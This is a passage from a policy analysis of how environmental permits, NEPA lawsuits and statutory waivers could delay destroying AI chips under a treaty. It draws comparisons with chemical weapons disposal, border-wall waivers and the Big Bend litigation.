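All four designs finish on the same day if the permit is large enough. If it is too small, a waiver saves 150 days compared with existing law, and a 45-day deadline saves 135. If a treaty allowed 120 days, the period MIRI's draft gives for moving chips into monitored facilities, every design except existing law with a small permit would finish in time. With an injunction, the design with the 45-day deadline would also finish too late, while the federal rule and the waiver would still finish just in time.

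These results depend heavily on the 180 days. If a state changed the permit in 60 days, the plant could finish on day 107 under existing law. The federal rule could easily be the slowest design if an agency began writing it only on day 0, because writing a rule and taking public comments often takes a year or more.

Much of the permit work could also happen before day 0. Scher and colleagues expect governments to prepare facilities and train staff before their proposed agreement takes effect, and to deal with the largest clusters of chips first. Most chips are in relatively few places, so officials would know early which recyclers needed bigger permits. They could also send some trays to a second plant.

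### The argument for a full waiver

A delay in destroying chips could harm people who live far from the shredder. If a state office held up American shredding for six months, it could damage a treaty as much as a long injunction would. People who think advanced AI could kill everyone would consider even a small chance of the treaty failing far worse than some extra dust around a recycling plant.

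The plant in the timeline would also release little dust, about 47 kilograms on the same assumptions about dust and filters as for a million accelerators. Electronics recyclers already do the same kind of work on a much larger scale.

The owners would also have a strong reason to delay. If each of the 100,000 chips earned $2 an hour, a figure chosen for illustration, a month's delay would be worth $144 million, far more than a lawsuit costs. NEPA does not protect purely financial interests, but an owner could pay for a suit by neighbours who sincerely worry about the dust. Unlike the Army, which wanted its permits, an owner who had to obtain one could also stall without suing anyone. It could file an incomplete application, answer the state's questions slowly and tell the federal government that it could not lawfully shred anything yet.

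Supporters of a full waiver can add that Congress cannot predict which law an opponent will use. In June 2026 a local development group in Presidio, Texas, sued over a planned border wall, claiming that the border agencies had broken a federal law by not coordinating with other parts of the government before altering a levee. *Trump admin responds to border wall lawsuit by waiving a law* (Cantrell, 2026) reports that the administration waived that law for the project two weeks later. If Congress had let officials waive only the laws on a fixed list, the officials might have had to ask for another statute.

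Congress could remove much of the owners' incentive to delay without waiving any environmental requirements. The statute could order owners to switch off their chips and let inspectors seal them on day 0. Switching off a computer creates no waste or dust, so environmental law gives nobody grounds to stop it, and owners would earn nothing from sealed chips while a permit was pending. Some owners would still stall in the hope that the treaty collapsed or a new government changed course. To limit that, Congress could make the recycler responsible for the permits and fine owners who failed to hand over their chips on time.

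In the Presidio case, however, the group had warned that changes to the levee could cause "deadly" flooding. The administration responded by waiving the law, which did not establish whether the levee was safe. A full waiver removes claims about real dangers along with claims that are only pretexts.

The small amount of dust does not clearly favour a waiver either, because the estimate assumes filters. Without them, the plant would release about 4.7 tonnes, a hundred times as much. Established recyclers would probably keep their filters under a waiver, and their injured workers could probably still claim compensation. But a government in a hurry would use a waiver mainly for temporary plants, whose operators might never have installed good filters.

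### What waivers achieved at the border

Border barriers provide the most evidence on broad waivers. Customs and Border Protection and the Defense Department installed about 458 miles of barrier between January 2017 and January 2021, according to GAO's *Southwest Border* (2023). About four-fifths of it replaced older barriers. The overall average was 2.2 miles a week, although the pace varied and the agencies awarded no contracts before October 2017. In November 2026 Customs and Border Protection was installing 12 miles a week, according to ABC News' *Court clears the way for border wall construction in Texas's Big Bend* (2026).

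The Secretary of Homeland Security could waive laws in both periods, so the waiver power alone does not explain why the work became so much faster. Money probably explains much of it. In *The Trump Administration's Border Wall Strategy*, written for Earthjustice, which opposes the wall, Sivaraman (2026) reports that Congress provided $46.5 billion in 2025, more than twice all earlier spending on border barriers. Sivaraman says construction had stalled in many places during Trump's first term because of a shortage of funds and lawsuits over money that Congress had meant for other purposes. The department has also issued a record number of waivers since 2025, which may have helped, but nobody has measured how fast the work would have gone without them.

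Land ownership also slowed the work. The agencies put 62 percent of the 2017 to 2021 border barrier on federal land, partly because buying private land could take years. They installed only 66 miles in Texas, where much of the border land is private. A law requiring the destruction of AI chips could face a similar problem, since nearly all of them are privately owned.

The construction caused serious damage. Tohono O'odham officials told GAO that contractors had blasted part of Monument Hill, a burial and ceremonial site in Arizona, and destroyed another burial site near a desert spring. In Organ Pipe Cactus National Monument, contractors raised a patrol road by as much as 8 feet in places, and the raised road blocked floodwater. In the Rio Grande Valley, construction weakened earthen levees, and the government later had to build concrete floodwalls to repair them.

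It is hard to say how much of this damage the waivers caused, partly because GAO did not compare these projects with similar ones built without waivers. The agencies still assessed the likely effects and asked for comments, but tribal and Interior Department officials found the information too vague to comment on usefully. Environmental review might have identified the burial sites and the drainage problems earlier, but NEPA would not have required the agencies to avoid them. GAO also heard that the projects had some benefits, such as less rubbish and less trampling of plants in one national forest.

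Some of the harm from the border wall came from stopping construction suddenly. When President Biden paused the work in January 2021, only about 69 miles had all their planned parts, such as lights and roads. Contractors left slopes bare and drains unfinished, and some sites stayed that way for more than a year. A chip programme that stopped halfway could leave drums of shredded boards and piles of lithium batteries. Existing law would require somebody to deal with them, but a full waiver might leave nobody responsible unless Congress added a duty to clean up.

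The Mountain Valley Pipeline also shows that removing legal obstacles does not finish a project. Its developer said it was about 94 percent complete in the summer of 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Mountain Valley Pipeline Litigation Tests Congress's Power to Limit Federal Court Jurisdiction* (2023). Construction resumed after the Supreme Court's order that July, but the pipeline did not open for more than ten months. The regional court also kept its power to review permits for later additions, according to ENR's *Remaining Mountain Valley Pipeline Opponent Suits Are Dismissed*.

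Congress could wait to pass that kind of provision until a chip programme stalled, but it could not count on passing one quickly. *Supreme Court rules in favor of Mountain Valley Pipeline* (Howe 2023) notes that the pipeline provision was a concession to one senator in a bill to raise the federal debt limit. Congress might not have a similar must-pass bill before it within a treaty's 120-day deadline.

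### Public consent and the Big Bend dispute

In the chemical weapons programme, local refusal sometimes caused longer delays than permit offices did. Newport's waste plan was delayed nearly two years while two proposed destinations fell through, and opposition in Kentucky and Colorado helped delay the whole programme's completion by years. If Congress waived the rules for a chip shredder, neighbours would lose their usual ways of checking its safety and might reasonably suspect it was unsafe.

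The dispute over Big Bend, a remote region of Texas with a national park, shows how this can happen even with a very broad waiver. Environmental groups sued over border wall construction in the park in June 2026 (Richards 2026, *Greens sue over border wall construction in Big Bend National Park*). In August, as heavy equipment moved in, a federal judge declined to rule quickly (Lee 2026, *As heavy equipment moves into Big Bend*). No court had stopped the work, but after bulldozers in the park angered people in both parties, Customs and Border Protection halted the clearing there until 30 September. Two days later, a judge issued an injunction that immediately stopped work across the region (Pskowski 2026, *Federal Judge Slams the Brakes on Big Bend Border Wall Construction*).

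The Supreme Court lifted the injunction on 9 November, 38 days after the judge issued it. The government said the injunction was costing nearly $500,000 a day (Silverman 2026, *Ketanji Brown Jackson breaks with SCOTUS on Big Bend border wall build*). At that rate, the pause cost up to $19 million. Public anger and the injunction together delayed work in the park by at most a little over two months, about as long as it would take to shred the chips in the timeline.

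Supporters of waivers can fairly reply that barriers kept going up elsewhere, and that a shredder in an industrial district would anger far fewer people than a steel wall through a national park. Most people would probably not notice the shredder. But a few determined towns could still cause trouble for a programme that needed many sites, especially if chip owners paid for the campaign.

### Constitutional challenges to a total waiver

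A total waiver leaves opponents with constitutional claims, so they concentrate on those. The Center for Biological Diversity made four in its motion against the Big Bend waivers. It relied on the major-questions doctrine, under which an official needs clear permission from Congress to make a decision of great political or economic importance. It also argued that the waivers violated the President's duty to execute the laws faithfully, that Congress had given away its power to make law, and that some of the waivers amounted to repealing statutes without a vote of Congress.

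The district judge thought Congress had probably not clearly authorised such broad waivers for the part of the border with the fewest arrests of migrants. The Supreme Court found the government "exceedingly likely to prevail", because the border law lets courts hear only constitutional claims and the Court does not regard the major-questions argument as one. Justice Jackson dissented without giving reasons. The case continues and the order is temporary, but it makes a long injunction against a similar waiver less likely. In the case about the Arizona fence, a federal judge in Washington had already rejected the arguments about repeal and delegated power in 2007.

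The safest way to draft a chip statute would be for Congress itself to name the requirements it was suspending and the work they no longer covered. Opponents could not then claim that an official had repealed a law or used power that Congress never clearly gave. But Congress might miss a law, as the Presidio case suggests. As a compromise, the statute could let an official add a law to the list, but only if that law was holding up a site, and only after the official had published reasons and a substitute safety standard. This would take a little longer than a total waiver but would keep some protection for the people nearby.

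### Where the chemical weapons comparison breaks down

Chemical weapons were dangerous both to store and to destroy, whereas switched-off chips pose no danger to people nearby. The environmental case for closely supervising their destruction is therefore much weaker, and so is the safety case for destroying them quickly. The reason to destroy chips quickly is national security, which a state air-quality office has no particular ability to judge.

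The number and location of the sites matter too. The Army had nine stocks and, from 1994, could not move munitions to another state, even if Kentucky or Colorado refused an incinerator. Trucks can carry AI servers to another state, so one slow permit office need not delay destruction nationwide unless Congress copies the transport ban. The largest data centres hold most of the chips, but the rest are scattered among many smaller owners and would involve many more places and state agencies than the Army dealt with.

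The Army also had to develop new kinds of plant, and its design changes repeatedly reopened the permits. Recyclers already shred circuit boards with equipment they can buy, and they do not need a trial burn to show that it works. Much of what GAO called permitting delay came from new equipment and mistakes in testing it, so a chip programme that used existing plants should avoid most of that delay.

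Supporters of existing law should worry most about the difference in ownership. Hardly anyone in the American dispute wanted to keep the chemical weapons, and the Army's opponents mostly wanted it to use another method to destroy them. Many chip owners, including a few of the richest companies in the world, would object to the destruction itself. The small delay that lawsuits caused the Army is therefore weak evidence of what would happen if a company with billions of dollars at stake paid for lawsuits against every recycler and permit.
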